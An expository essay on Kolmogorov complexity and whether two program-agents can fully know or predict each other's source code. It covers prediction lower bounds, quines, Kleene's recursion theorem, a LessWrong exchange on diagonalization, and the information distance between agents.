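# Kolmogorov complexity as a limit on two agents' knowledge of each other's source code

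## What does it mean for one agent to know another's source code?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. The measure also applies to agents, since an agent can be a program that receives a description of a situation and outputs an action. This seems to prevent two agents from both knowing each other fully. If agent A can predict everything agent B does, A must hold at least as much information as B's behaviour contains. A also needs further information to act on its predictions, so A is more complex than B, and B cannot hold a full model of A. The first step of this argument is close to a theorem, but it is much less clear whether the rest follows from it.

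habryka (2025), in *Diagonalization*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion without counting bits. The post calls an agent "strictly more competent" than another if it can cheaply predict everything the other will do, including how the other reacts to its attempts at prediction. The stronger agent then in some sense contains the weaker one. The weaker agent cannot predict the stronger one in return, on this argument, because perfect prediction in both directions would start an infinite regress and contradict a basic result about computers, the unsolvability of the halting problem.

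Several theories depend on the answer. Game theorists study players that are computer programs and can read each other's source code before they move, a setting that Caspar Oesterheld discusses in AXRP's *49* (2026), an episode of a research podcast. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle of decision theory, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a smaller, visible sum. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* covers the variant in which the player has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. In acausal trade, two agents that cannot communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. If at most one of two agents could fully predict the other, the versions of these theories that require perfect foresight on both sides would rest on an impossible assumption.

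### Having the code and foreseeing the action

Knowing another agent's source code can mean three different things. An agent may have the text in memory. It may also be able to run that text, which takes an interpreter for the language, enough memory and enough time. Or it may know what the code will output before the other agent acts. According to *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, if a player's choice is hard to guess, Newcomb's predictor would need a highly accurate measurement of the relevant aspects of the player's brain and a very powerful computer to simulate the player's thinking. The measurement supplies the text and the computer runs it. Even with both, the predictor can predict the choice only if the simulation finishes before the player chooses.

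An agent that has another's source code can predict the other's behavior by reasoning about the code as well as by running it. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) points out that an agent can manipulate and reason about another's code without executing it, much as a programmer can see that some function never returns a negative number. If B's entire program is "answer yes", anyone who can read it knows what B will do.

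In general, though, a program's output cannot be worked out from its text, because the halting problem is unsolvable. The problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. If a program H could do this, we could write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if p would stop, and stops if p would run forever. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

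No method can predict every agent's answer from its source code, because such a method would solve the halting problem. For any program p, we can build an agent that runs p and answers yes once p stops. Predicting whether this agent will answer yes means predicting whether p will stop. For example, an agent might search the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and agree to cooperate if it finds one. Its program takes a few lines, but predicting whether it will ever cooperate requires settling Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture that no such number exists.

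The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a particular agent may still be able to predict what another particular agent will do. The problem also doesn't arise for an agent that is certain to answer in every situation, because a predictor can run it and wait for the answer, though the predictor may not have enough time.

The obstacle is not a shortage of storage either, which matters for an argument about how much one agent can contain. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe a number Ω, the probability that a universal computer stops when coin tosses supply its program. The first 10,000 binary digits of Ω are enough to decide, for every program of up to 10,000 bits, whether it stops. So the missing foresight about an enormous class of programs would fit in about a kilobyte. But Ω is uncomputable. No program can generate its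 digits one after another, and an agent could use the first 10,000 only if it carried essentially that much information from the start. (It would also need an absurd amount of time to extract the answers.)

### Kolmogorov complexity

To measure how much information an agent contains, we first fix a universal machine, a computer that can run any program supplied to it as data. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine output x and stop. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it and the number 10,000 takes only about 14 bits to write. The first million binary digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high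 complexity.

The definition appears to depend on the choice of machine or programming language. The invariance theorem shows that it hardly does. Let K₁ and K₂ be the complexities that two universal languages assign. Someone can write, in the first language, an interpreter for the second, of some fixed length c. Put that interpreter in front of the shortest program for x in the second language, and the result is a program for x in the first language that is only c bits longer. The same works in reverse, so for a suitable c

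|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The number c depends on the two languages and not on x. Such a fixed overhead is called an additive constant, usually written O(1), and nearly every statement about K holds only up to such a constant. As Grünwald and Vitányi note, it therefore means little to say that one particular string has some exact complexity, and the theory works best for strings of increasing length, where the constant stops mattering.

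Kolmogorov complexity has two common versions. K denotes the version in which every program marks its own end. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) mostly uses the plain version, which drops that requirement. For any string, the two values differ by at most a term on the order of the logarithm of the string's length.

A program that receives another string y as input may need fewer bits to produce x. The smallest number of bits such a program can have is called the conditional complexity, K(x|y). Shen describes it as roughly the number of bits a person must send to a friend who already has y so that she can reconstruct x. It never exceeds K(x) by more than a constant, since she can ignore y, and it is close to zero when a simple procedure turns y into x. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) applies this measure to agents by treating an agent's inputs and outputs as a finite string. If a is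 everything that agent A holds and b is agent B's source code, K(b|a) is the number of bits A still needs to write out B's code.

A chain rule connects these quantities. Write K(x,y) for the complexity of the pair, and x* for the shortest program that outputs x. Then

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x*) + O(1).

You can describe two strings by describing one, x, and then adding the information still needed to produce the other. The length of the shortest joint description is the sum of the lengths of these two parts, where the second part is measured given x*, the shortest program for x. If x itself is given instead of x*, the rule holds up to a logarithmic term.

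One can clearly describe the pair (x,y) by describing y and then x given y. Shen shows by counting that no description is substantially shorter, ignoring logarithmic terms. Suppose the pair has complexity k. At most about 2^k pairs are that simple, and a program can list them by running all short programs in parallel. If y occurs in 2^m of these pairs, someone who has y can pick out x by its position among the strings paired with y, which takes m bits. At most about 2^(k−m) strings can occur in that many pairs, so y's position in the list of such strings takes k − m bits. Together the two positions take k bits, so the two-step description is about as short as the best description of the pair.

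The overlap between two strings is their algorithmic mutual information:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y).

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the mutual information of x and y as the number of bits they can share in a joint description. Suppose two agents have incompressible source codes of 5,000 bits each, of which 2,000 bits are a module they both use and the rest is unrelated. The pair has complexity 8,000, the mutual information is 2,000, and each agent lacks 3,000 bits of the other's code. By the chain rule, the mutual information is also K(y) − K(y|x*), the amount by which having x reduces the description of y, and having y reduces the description of x by the same amount. Information is therefore symmetric up to a constant, meaning that the two agents' codes reveal equally many bits about each other.

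No deterministic algorithm can increase the information that one string has about another by more than a constant, a result that *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves and credits to Leonid Levin. An agent that lacks 3,000 bits of another's code therefore cannot get them by thinking harder. They have to come from outside, whether from observation, the other agent or whoever wrote its code.

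### Why most strings are incompressible

A string is incompressible if it has no description appreciably shorter than itself. That such strings exist, and that almost all strings are of this kind, follows from counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits. The programs shorter than n − c bits number at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1,

and each outputs at most one string. So fewer than one n-bit string in 2^c has a complexity below n − c. For strings of 1,000 bits, fewer than one in a thousand has a description shorter than 990 bits, and fewer than one in a million has one shorter than 980. Anyone who wants an incompressible string can toss a coin and be nearly certain to have one.

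Two agents could obey an exact law about their complexities without either being able to work out the numbers in it, because K is uncomputable, meaning that no program outputs K(x) for every x. If one existed, a short program could use it to search for the first string of complexity at least m. That program would need only a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log₂ m bits to describe m, which for large m is far less than m. The string it found would then have a description shorter than its complexity, a contradiction. One can still bound K(x) from above by running more and more programs for longer and recording the shortest that has output x so far. The bound eventually reaches K(x), but in general nobody can tell when it has. A lower bound can also be true but unprovable. Shen observes that a string of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity above 100,000, but that the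 usual versions of formal arithmetic and set theory cannot prove this of the string in question.

### Source code and behaviour

An agent's source code is the text of its program, and its behaviour is the function from situations to actions that the program computes. Grünwald and Vitányi extend Kolmogorov complexity from strings to functions by defining a function's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it. The complexity of a behaviour is therefore at most the complexity of any source code for it, plus a constant for an interpreter.

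A program's source code can be arbitrarily more complex than its behaviour. Adding a comment of a million random characters makes the source code vastly more complex but doesn't change what the program does. A predictor could foresee every action of such an agent without knowing what the comment contains. So "A knows B" is ambiguous even after we distinguish knowing B's text from predicting B's behaviour, because the text may contain far more than the behaviour requires.

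In a simple example, an agent faces 1,000 situations, numbered 1 to 1,000, and answers yes or no in each. Its builder tossed a coin for each situation and recorded the results in a table, which happens to be an incompressible string of 1,000 bits. The source code consists of this table and a few lines that look up the right entry, so its complexity is 1,000 bits plus a constant. The behaviour is about as complex, because any program that computes it can be run on all 1,000 situations to print the table, which has no short description. By contrast, if an agent answers yes only in the even-numbered situations, its behaviour can be described in one line, however long its builder makes the code.

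The coin-toss agent always answers, and quickly, so the halting problem does not arise and a predictor that has the table can foresee everything. A predictor that has only the first 400 answers still lacks about 600 bits. If those 400 made the rest appreciably cheaper to describe, the two parts together would give a short description of the whole table, which does not exist. (On an awkward machine the additive constant could be large next to 1,000 bits. The same agent with a million situations would make the point as well.)

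Let a and b be the source codes of two agents, each including whatever data the agent holds. The agents have full mutual knowledge when each can derive the other's complete code from its own. This requires that K(b|a) and K(a|b) both be close to zero and that each agent have the short procedure that does the conversion. Mutual knowledge is weaker than common knowledge, which also requires each agent to know that the other knows, to know that the other knows this, and so on without end.

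## Must a perfect predictor be at least as complex as the agent it predicts?

A predictor of agent B must reproduce B's behaviour, but it doesn't need B's source code. The first step of the argument from complexity should therefore be that if A can predict everything B does, A is at least as complex as B's behaviour. This is a theorem if we add a term for the complexity of extracting the predictions from A.

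### The lower bound

Let a be A's source code, including whatever data A holds. Suppose that some program of e bits takes a as input and outputs a program that computes B's behaviour. We can call e the extraction cost. Then

K(B's behaviour) ≤ K(a) + e + O(1).

To prove this, we build a program for B's behaviour out of A. We start with the shortest program that outputs a, which is K(a) bits long, and append the e-bit extraction program. In front of both, we put fixed instructions that run the first program to get a, run the second on a to get a program for B's behaviour, and run that program on any given situation. These instructions are the same for every pair of agents, so they add only a constant number of bits. The whole program is K(a) + e + O(1) bits long, so the shortest program for B's behaviour is at most that long.

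The bound is an instance of a general fact, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + O(1) for any computable function f. Processing a string adds at most as much information as it takes to describe the processing. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, proves the corresponding fact for plain Kolmogorov complexity. There we also have to mark where the extraction program stops, which takes about 2 log₂ e extra bits for a program of e bits, or about nine for a 20-bit program.

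If A only predicts B, the instructions for extracting the prediction have a small constant length, since A's program already computes B's behaviour. If A predicts B in order to decide something else, the instructions must specify where in A's program to find the prediction. "Use the subroutine that begins on line 40,000" takes 16 bits for the line number and a fixed number of bits for the rest. The instructions could also be to ask A a certain question and read its answer.

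We cannot leave e out, because without a limit on it the extraction program could contain a complete program for B and ignore A. Every agent would then count as a predictor of every other. The smallest possible e is, up to a constant, K(B's behaviour | a), the number of bits that someone with all of A's code would still need to compute B's behaviour.

A need not contain anything that looks like a copy of B. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) uses a similar measure to define when a controller R contains a model of the system W that it controls. R contains a model if knowing R shortens the shortest description of W, meaning K(W|R) < K(W), and it can pass this test without containing a replica of W. A predictor could likewise store B's behaviour in scrambled form, as long as short instructions unscramble it. But a perfect predictor needs all the bits of B's behaviour, while a controller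 can pass Ruffini's test with only some of the bits of W.

The coin-toss agent's behaviour over its 1,000 situations has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. If 20 bits of instructions are enough to extract that behaviour from A, then A's complexity is at least 980 bits, minus a constant. If A's complexity is only 600 bits, the instructions must supply the other 400, so it would be odd to credit A with the prediction.

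A can be complex enough to predict B and still lack the information it needs. Suppose someone tosses the coins only after A's code is finished. A theorem of Gács implies that, whatever A's code is, at least 99.9 percent of the possible tables take 989 bits or more to describe to someone who has that code. This follows from the same counting argument that shows most strings are incompressible. Even if A's code contained a billion bits, it would almost certainly lack nearly all the information about B.

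### The smallest perfect predictor

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a matching upper bound. Legg's predictors see the first n symbols of an infinite binary sequence and guess the next one. An agent fits this setting if it faces situations in a numbered order and answers each with yes (1) or no (0).

Legg's Lemma 3.1 shows that every sequence a program can compute has a predictor that gets every symbol right and is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the sequence. The proof builds this predictor from q, the shortest program that generates the sequence, and a few fixed lines of code. The predictor counts the n symbols it has seen, runs q until q has produced n + 1 symbols, and outputs the last one. It may be very slow, but Legg puts no limit on time or memory.

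The same construction works if the situations come in no particular order, because a predictor can run the shortest program for B's behaviour on the situation at hand. The least complex perfect predictor of B is therefore as complex as B's behaviour, to within a constant. The argument about two agents requires A to be more complex than B, a stronger claim that nothing so far supports.

### Bits that come in through the input

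An interpreter for a programming language can be a short program. Given B's source code and a situation, it outputs B's action. It can do this for a billion different agents, each far more complex than the interpreter, which seems to contradict the lower bound.

But the interpreter cannot predict any of these agents without their code, so the bound applies to the interpreter and B's code together. By the chain rule, which *Algorithmic Statistics* calls the additivity of complexity, the complexity of this pair is the interpreter's complexity plus whatever B's code adds to it. For the coin-toss agent, the code adds about 1,000 bits.

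We therefore have to distinguish an agent from its input. An agent that looks up B's code in a library has those bits only while it has the library. Newcomb's predictor may have a program much simpler than the player if it gets its bits by measuring the player's brain. The bound applies to what A holds when it predicts, not to A's program before it met B.

### Finding one agent among all programs

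A short program can run every possible program. It runs one step of the first, then another step of the first and one of the second, and so on, so every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. B's program is among them, so in a sense the short program contains B, along with every other agent.

The instructions for extracting B from the short program must specify which program is B's, however, so they supply the complexity that the short program lacks. For example, a program that lists all 2^1000 tables of 1,000 answers needs to contain little more than the number 1,000, but specifying B's table by its position in the list takes up to 1,000 bits. Gács proves that for any finite set whose members a program can list, a position in the list is enough to specify a member, and that most members have no much shorter description.

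Yudkowsky (2008) makes the same point about the universe in *Complexity and Intelligence*. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, a program of about that length could simulate the whole universe, including every planet, so the universe's complexity would be about 500 bits. Earth alone would be much more complex, because a program that outputs only Earth must also specify where in the universe to look. Yudkowsky estimates that in a large enough universe, this takes about as much information as listing the positions of all Earth's atoms.

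A self-contained program, with no input and no source of randomness, cannot output anything appreciably more complex than itself, because the program is already a description of its output. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth, and prints the highest scorer. However intricate the winner is, it is no more complex than the program that simulates and scores the organisms. To print an arbitrary organism instead, the program would also need that organism's number, which takes up to 147 bits.

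The state of a deterministic system can become more complex over time, but only slightly. Aaronson points out in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that specifying the state after t steps requires the initial state, the rules and t itself, which takes about log₂ t bits. The state after a million steps can therefore be about 20 bits more complex than the initial state. Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that a closed system can never increase in complexity, is thus slightly too strong for intermediate states, but the correction rarely matters because it is under 150 bits even after 10^44 steps.

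The companion fact also limits what agents can build. If A writes another agent's source code using only information it already has, anyone with A's code can derive the new agent's code by rerunning A. In the sense of the lower bound, A therefore already has all the information about the agent it built. To build an agent it lacks information about, A needs bits from outside, which can come from coin tosses.

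### Large programs with simple behaviour

If the coin-toss agent's builder pads its source code with a million random bits, a perfect predictor can be a thousand times less complex than that code. This does not violate the bound, which concerns behaviour only. Legg adopts the same convention in a proof about predictors, taking a predictor's complexity to be the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. (In practice we cannot always tell padding from working code, since deciding whether a program will ever reach a given line is the halting problem again.)

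The number of situations also limits how complex a behaviour can be. For N yes-or-no situations, a table of N bits records everything B will do. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a bound on the complexity of such a table of N + 2 log₂ N bits plus a constant, where the logarithmic term is needed to mark where the table ends. For 1,000 situations, that is about 1,020 bits plus the constant. The bound holds however B arrives at its answers, even if B is a billion-bit program that simulates an entire civilization before each one.

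The table often compresses further. If an agent says yes in only 10 of the 1,000 situations, there are about 2^78 ways to choose which 10. A formula in Gács then gives the table a complexity of at most 78 bits, plus a couple of dozen bits to record the numbers 10 and 1,000, plus the usual constant.

The table stops being useful when there are many possible situations. If an agent receives 300-bit messages, its table has 2^300 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. B's own source code is then almost certainly the shorter description.

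### When early mistakes do not count

So far A has had to be right every time. Legg mostly uses a weaker standard, under which a predictor can learn to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however late.

The lower bound fails under this standard, which allows a predictor finitely many errors. Legg's Lemma 3.2 uses a sequence made of an incompressible string of any length followed by endless zeros. Its complexity grows with the length of the string, but a predictor that always outputs 0 learns the sequence. The corresponding agent takes its first 1,000 answers from a table of coin tosses and answers no from then on. A predictor that always outputs no will be wrong about 500 times, all within those first 1,000 answers.

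The proof of the lower bound fails here at the extraction step. The predictor's program computes "always no", which is not B's behaviour. To recover B's behaviour, we would have to add a list of the predictor's mistakes. These are exactly the situations in which B says yes, so the list is the same as the table and takes 1,000 bits.

The trick also works when the agent never becomes simple, as Legg's second example shows. In it, a random string of n bits repeats forever. Removing any whole number of repetitions from the start leaves a sequence about as complex as the string. A single fixed predictor can still learn every such sequence by assuming the shortest period that fits all the symbols so far. Each wrong guess rules out a period, so it makes at most about n mistakes. By the time it stops making mistakes, it has received the whole string through its input, much as the interpreter received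 B's code, whereas the predictor that always outputs 0 never receives the string and does not need it.

Legg uses these examples to motivate a second measure of a sequence's complexity, the length of the shortest predictor that can learn it. This length exceeds the Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, and it can stay near zero however large the Kolmogorov complexity is. But Legg also proves that some sequences can be learned only by predictors almost as complex as the sequences themselves.

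The weaker standard is more useful when the agents meet often. A predictor that faces the same agent thousands of times may be able to tolerate 500 mistakes. Newcomb's predictor has to fill the box before the player's first choice, so it has no earlier errors to learn from.

### Complexity and intelligence

The lower bound applies to the number of bits a predictor holds and has little to do with its ability. Yudkowsky makes this distinction in reply to the argument that a mind cut off from the world cannot improve itself because its complexity cannot grow. He points out that a mind that takes in random bits becomes more complex but no better at mathematics. Random noise has the highest complexity among strings of a given length.

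Aaronson describes a measure called sophistication that comes closer to the everyday meaning of "complex". The sophistication of a string is the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string is a typical member, rather than of the string itself. A table of 1,000 coin tosses is a typical member of the set of all 1,000-bit strings, which takes one line to describe, so the table has nearly maximal complexity but hardly any sophistication. A perfect predictor of the coin-toss agent therefore has to store nearly 1,000 bits, even though the agent's behaviour has little structure.

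But an impressive agent can have low complexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games without human data. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are simple to describe. If the random choices in its training come from a generator with a short seed, the trained player has low Kolmogorov complexity, even though the model is large. Finzi and colleagues consider it a mistake to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, and they partly blame the assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. With unlimited computing power, a perfect predictor of AlphaZero could be a short program that repeats the training and then plays the same moves. The coin-toss agent is easy to build with a coin and a notebook, but no such short program can predict it.

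## Does the complexity bound stop two agents from fully knowing each other?

The complexity bound does not stop two agents from fully knowing each other. It requires a predictor to be at least as complex as what it predicts, and two equally complex agents both meet this requirement. Full mutual knowledge does rule out private information, and agents that start out unrelated need a definite amount of extra memory to achieve it.

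### The bound in both directions

Let a and b again be the source codes of A and B, including all the data they hold. The shortest program for a, followed by the K(b|a) bits that A still lacks, is a program for b. The same holds with the agents exchanged, so

K(b) ≤ K(a) + K(b|a) + O(1) and K(a) ≤ K(b) + K(a|b) + O(1).

The complexity bound does not stop two agents from fully knowing each other. When they do, K(b|a) and K(a|b) are both close to zero, and the bound then implies only that K(a) and K(b) differ by at most a constant. An agent and its exact copy meet both conditions.

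To know B fully, A must be at least as complex as B. The argument from complexity gets its contradiction by adding that A needs further information to act on its predictions, which supposedly makes A strictly more complex than B. But suppose A's rule for using predictions takes 300 bits. If B uses the same rule, B's code already contains those bits, so they don't make A more complex than B. If B lacks them, B does not yet know A fully, but the bound doesn't prevent B from acquiring them.

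Predicting each other's behaviour requires even less. If two agents behave identically, each can predict the other perfectly by working out what it would do itself, even if padding makes one agent's source code far more complex than the other's.

### The regress argument

Another argument for the same conclusion relies on infinite regress rather than on counting bits. If A and B each hold a complete model of the other, then A's model of B includes B's model of A, which includes A's model of B, and so on. No finite program can contain this endless series of models. A complete map that lies on the ground it depicts raises the same puzzle, because it would have to show itself, including its own image of itself, and so on.

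The argument is correct if each model is a literal copy. If A's source code contains B's source code in quotation marks, A's text is longer than B's, and B's text cannot also be longer than A's. The tutorial *Self Aware Programs* describes the same obstacle for a single program that is supposed to print its own source code. A program consisting of a print command and a quoted text is always longer than the text it prints.

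But full mutual knowledge only requires that each agent can derive the other's code, and a program can print a text that it does not contain word for word. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, after the logician Willard Van Orman Quine. Quines are trivial to write in some languages. The tutorial mentions that in GW-BASIC the one-line program "10 LIST" prints itself, because LIST prints whatever program is in memory. In a language without such a command, the program can use a stored text twice, once with quotation marks around it and once without.

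### Two programs that print each other

The same method gives two different programs that print each other, using two commands. "Quote p" prints a line that defines p: the letter p, an equals sign, and, in quotation marks, the text stored under p. "Print p" prints the stored text alone. Each command's output starts on a new line.

Programs A and B can both begin with the same two definitions, of p and q, and end with one line of commands. To print B, A has to print the two definitions and then B's last line. To print A, B has to print the two definitions and then A's last line. If p stores A's last line and q stores B's, then A's last line must be "quote p, quote q, print q", and B's must be "quote p, quote q, print p". Filling in p and q with these two lines completes the definitions.

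Program A:

```
p = "quote p, quote q, print q"
q = "quote p, quote q, print p"
quote p, quote q, print q
```

Program B:

```
p = "quote p, quote q, print q"
q = "quote p, quote q, print p"
quote p, quote q, print p
```

When A runs, its first two commands print the two definitions. Its third command prints the text stored under q, which is B's last line. The output is exactly B's source code. B prints the same two definitions and then the text stored under p, which gives A's source code.

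Nothing is nested here, because the stored texts do not contain the definitions. The quote command rebuilds a definition by putting quotation marks around a text that the program already has. (If the language has no quote command, we have to define one inside p and q, which adds a fixed number of bits.)

The two programs have the same length, and we can give them other work to do. Suppose we add instructions for playing chess to A's last line and instructions for pricing insurance to B's. If we make the same additions to p and q, each program still prints the other's complete code, but each must now store both sets of instructions.

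### Kleene's recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem makes this kind of construction routine. For any computable procedure f(x,y), there is a program c that outputs f(c,y) for every input y. We can therefore write an agent as if it would be given its own source code, and the theorem guarantees that there is an agent that does the same thing without that input.

The proof in *Self Aware Programs* relies on a simple operation, s, that builds an input into a program. If r is a program with two inputs, s(r,x) is the text of r with its first input fixed at x.

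1. Let r be a program that, on inputs x and y, computes f(s(x,x), y).
2. Let c be s(r,r), the program r with its own text built in as the first input.
3. Running c on y is the same as running r on the inputs r and y. By step 1 this gives f(s(r,r), y), and s(r,r) is c.

So c outputs f(c,y). The text of c is about twice as long as it would otherwise be, since it includes r's text as data, but its complexity is higher by only a constant, because a fixed rule produces c from r. Knowing its own code therefore adds almost nothing to an agent's complexity.

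The two-agent version needs one more step. Let f and g be any two procedures that choose an action given the other agent's source code and a situation y. We build B by taking a program for g and fixing its first input as A's source code a, so B's source code is b = s(g,a). A should then act according to f(s(g,a), y). This is a computable procedure with inputs a and y, so the recursion theorem gives us a program a that acts this way. Each agent therefore has the other's complete code, whatever f and g do with it.

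In this construction, B's text quotes A's text in full and is longer, yet A can derive all of B's text. We can't tell from the lengths of two programs which one knows the other.

The theorem does not guarantee that either agent ever acts. If each agent decides by running the other and waiting for its answer, A runs B, which runs A, and neither ever answers. This regress comes from how the agents decide, not from what they know about each other, and it disappears if one of them answers without waiting for the other. Suppose A says yes in even-numbered situations, and B runs A until A answers and then gives the same answer. B always finishes, so after giving its own answer, A can run B and print a correct prediction of B too. Agents can also avoid the regress by reasoning about each other's code or comparing it with their own.

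### The exchange on LessWrong

habryka's LessWrong post *Diagonalization*, published on 16 November 2025, claimed without further conditions that if one agent can predict another, the second cannot predict the first. A commenter replied that this follows only if one of the agents acts contrary to the other's prediction. Otherwise, the commenter argued, there is no regress and probably no useful way to order agents by size. The commenter gave the example of a Python program that prints a Java program that prints the original Python program.

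The reply also addressed the post's appeal to the halting problem, which only rules out a predictor that works for all programs. The commenter pointed to the variant of Newcomb's problem in which the player is more powerful than the predictor. The predictor can still predict the player in that variant if the player keeps its own reasoning predictable.

habryka accepted the correction, said that no strict ordering of agents had been intended, and rewrote the passage. The revised claim concerns two agents in a zero-sum game who predict each other perfectly and also play the best reply to what they predict. In rock, paper, scissors, if A foresees that B will play rock, A plays paper. But B foresees the paper and plays scissors, so A's prediction was wrong after all.

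This version is sound, except that the post describes the game as having no Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Rock, paper, scissors has one, in which both players choose at random with equal probabilities. It lacks only an equilibrium in which the players don't randomize. The contradiction in this version depends on what the agents do with their predictions, not on how much information they hold.

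Another commenter objected that quines show the absence of a regress only within a formal system, which rests on its own assumptions. That is a reasonable caution about applying the result to people or physical machines. But the original claim was an argument about computation, so a counterexample made of two programs is enough to refute it.

### No private information

Full mutual knowledge is still a demanding condition, because it requires that neither agent hold more than a constant number of bits of information that the other lacks. Suppose A stores a 300-bit password that it chose by tossing coins and has never revealed. Then K(a|b) is almost certainly about 300 or more, and B cannot derive A's code. B may still predict everything A does if the password never affects A's actions.

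*Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010) defines the distance between two strings x and y as the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x). Applied to two agents' source codes, this measures how far the agents are from fully knowing each other. Either number alone would be misleading. For example, the empty string is easy to derive from any string, but a long random string is not close to it. Similarly, an agent that stores the source code of a thousand other agents knows each of them, even if none of them knows it.

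The distance between two agents that fully know each other is close to zero. By the triangle inequality, which holds up to a constant, the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. So if A and B fully know each other, and B and C do too, then A and C also fully know each other.

For any given B, very few agents are this close. Each source code needs a different program to produce it from b, and there are fewer than 2^(c+1) programs of at most c bits, so fewer than 2^(c+1) agents lie within c bits of B. For c = 20, that is fewer than 2^21, or about two million. There are 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible 1,000-bit source codes. If we picked A at random from these, the chance that it would be within 20 bits of B would be less than one in 10^294.

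K only allows programs that mark their own end, so we can halve the bound using an inequality that Bédard (2025) proves with a picture in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. We assign each program the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. A program of length l occupies an interval of length 2^(−l). No program is the beginning of another, so the intervals don't overlap, and their lengths add up to at most 1. Each program of c bits or fewer has an interval of length at least 2^(−c), so there are at most 2^c such programs, or about one million for c = 20.

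B has some close neighbours. Bennett and colleagues show that the number of strings within d bits of a given string is roughly 2^d, reduced by a factor that depends on how many bits it takes to specify d. Altering a short stretch of B's code is one way to find such neighbours.

These counts apply to agents chosen independently, and we can infer little from them about an agent and its copy, or about two agents that have already exchanged information. But two agents with the same builder can still lack much of each other's code. Bennett and colleagues show that if a set of 2^d strings has a very short description, almost any two of its members are at least about d bits apart, ignoring logarithmic terms. Suppose a company can produce 2^300 variants of an agent from a simple template and picks two at random. Each will almost certainly lack about 300 bits of the other's code, even if nearly all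 of their code is identical.

### Swapping source codes

Agents can eliminate their private information by sharing it with each other. Suppose agents A and B start with independent, incompressible source codes a and b, each 1,000 bits long. At first, each agent lacks about 1,000 bits of the other's code. They then exchange codes and store what they receive, so A holds a followed by b, and B holds b followed by a. By the chain rule, each now holds about 2,000 bits of information.

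The regress seems to return at this point. B has changed by receiving A's code, so A's copy of B is out of date. If A stored B's new state of 2,000 bits next to its own code, A would grow to 3,000 bits, B would have to catch up, and so on. But A doesn't need to store B's new state. A knows the rule of the swap, so it can compute that B now holds B's old code followed by A's, and it has both. The rule takes a fixed number of bits, and one swap is enough. (If A cannot tell whether its message arrived, it lacks one more bit.)

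The agents can't manage with much less than 2,000 bits each. Write a′ and b′ for their states after the swap, and suppose that neither has forgotten its original code, so that a can be derived from a′ and b from b′. If A can derive b′, it can also derive b. Then a′ determines both a and b, which gives

K(a′) ≥ K(a,b) − O(1) ≈ 2,000.

The same holds for b′. An agent with room for only 1,500 bits could store its own code and half of the other's, but not the remaining 500 bits.

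A could get around the limit by forgetting its own code and replacing it with B's. There would then be two identical 1,000-bit agents that know each other completely, but nothing would be left of A. The limit therefore applies to agents that want to know each other and remain what they were.

The memory each agent needs is K(a,b), so it is smaller when the codes overlap. Two agents of 5,000 bits that share a module of 2,000 bits need 8,000 bits each rather than 10,000. The requirement also grows with the number of agents. For a hundred independent 1,000-bit agents to all know each other, each needs about 100,000 bits.

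The swap takes 2,000 bits of messages, but someone who already has both codes could do it by sending both agents the same 1,000-bit message. Bennett and colleagues consider the string that has a 1 wherever two codes differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If A flips its own bits at the marked positions, it gets B's code, and B can get A's code the same way. More generally, they prove that for any two strings, one program converts each into the other, and its length is the distance between them, up to a logarithmic term. The theorem does not account for computing time. Neither A nor B can write the message alone, because working out where the codes differ requires having both.

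Agents whose codes are related can send less. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (Romashchenko and Zimand, 2018) gives an example in which Alice knows a random line and Bob knows a random point on it, in a geometry with finitely many points. Suppose each number in this geometry takes 500 bits. Alice's line has a slope and an intercept, and Bob's point has two coordinates, so each holds 1,000 bits. Together they hold only 1,500, because a point on a known line takes 500 bits to specify. If Alice sends the slope, Bob can work out the intercept from his point. If Bob then sends his first coordinate, Alice can work out the second from her line. They have exchanged 1,000 bits, and each now needs 1,500 bits of memory to store both the line and the point.

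Romashchenko and Zimand also consider three parties who each hold a point on the same line. With the same numbers, each party has 1,000 bits and all three together have 2,500, so each lacks 1,500 bits, which the other two must supply between them. These requirements add up to 4,500 bits but count every message twice, so the parties must send at least 2,250 bits in total. Sending 750 bits each is enough, up to logarithmic terms. For strings in general, their protocols are randomized, may be very slow, and assume that the parties know the complexities of the strings, which no program can compute in every case.

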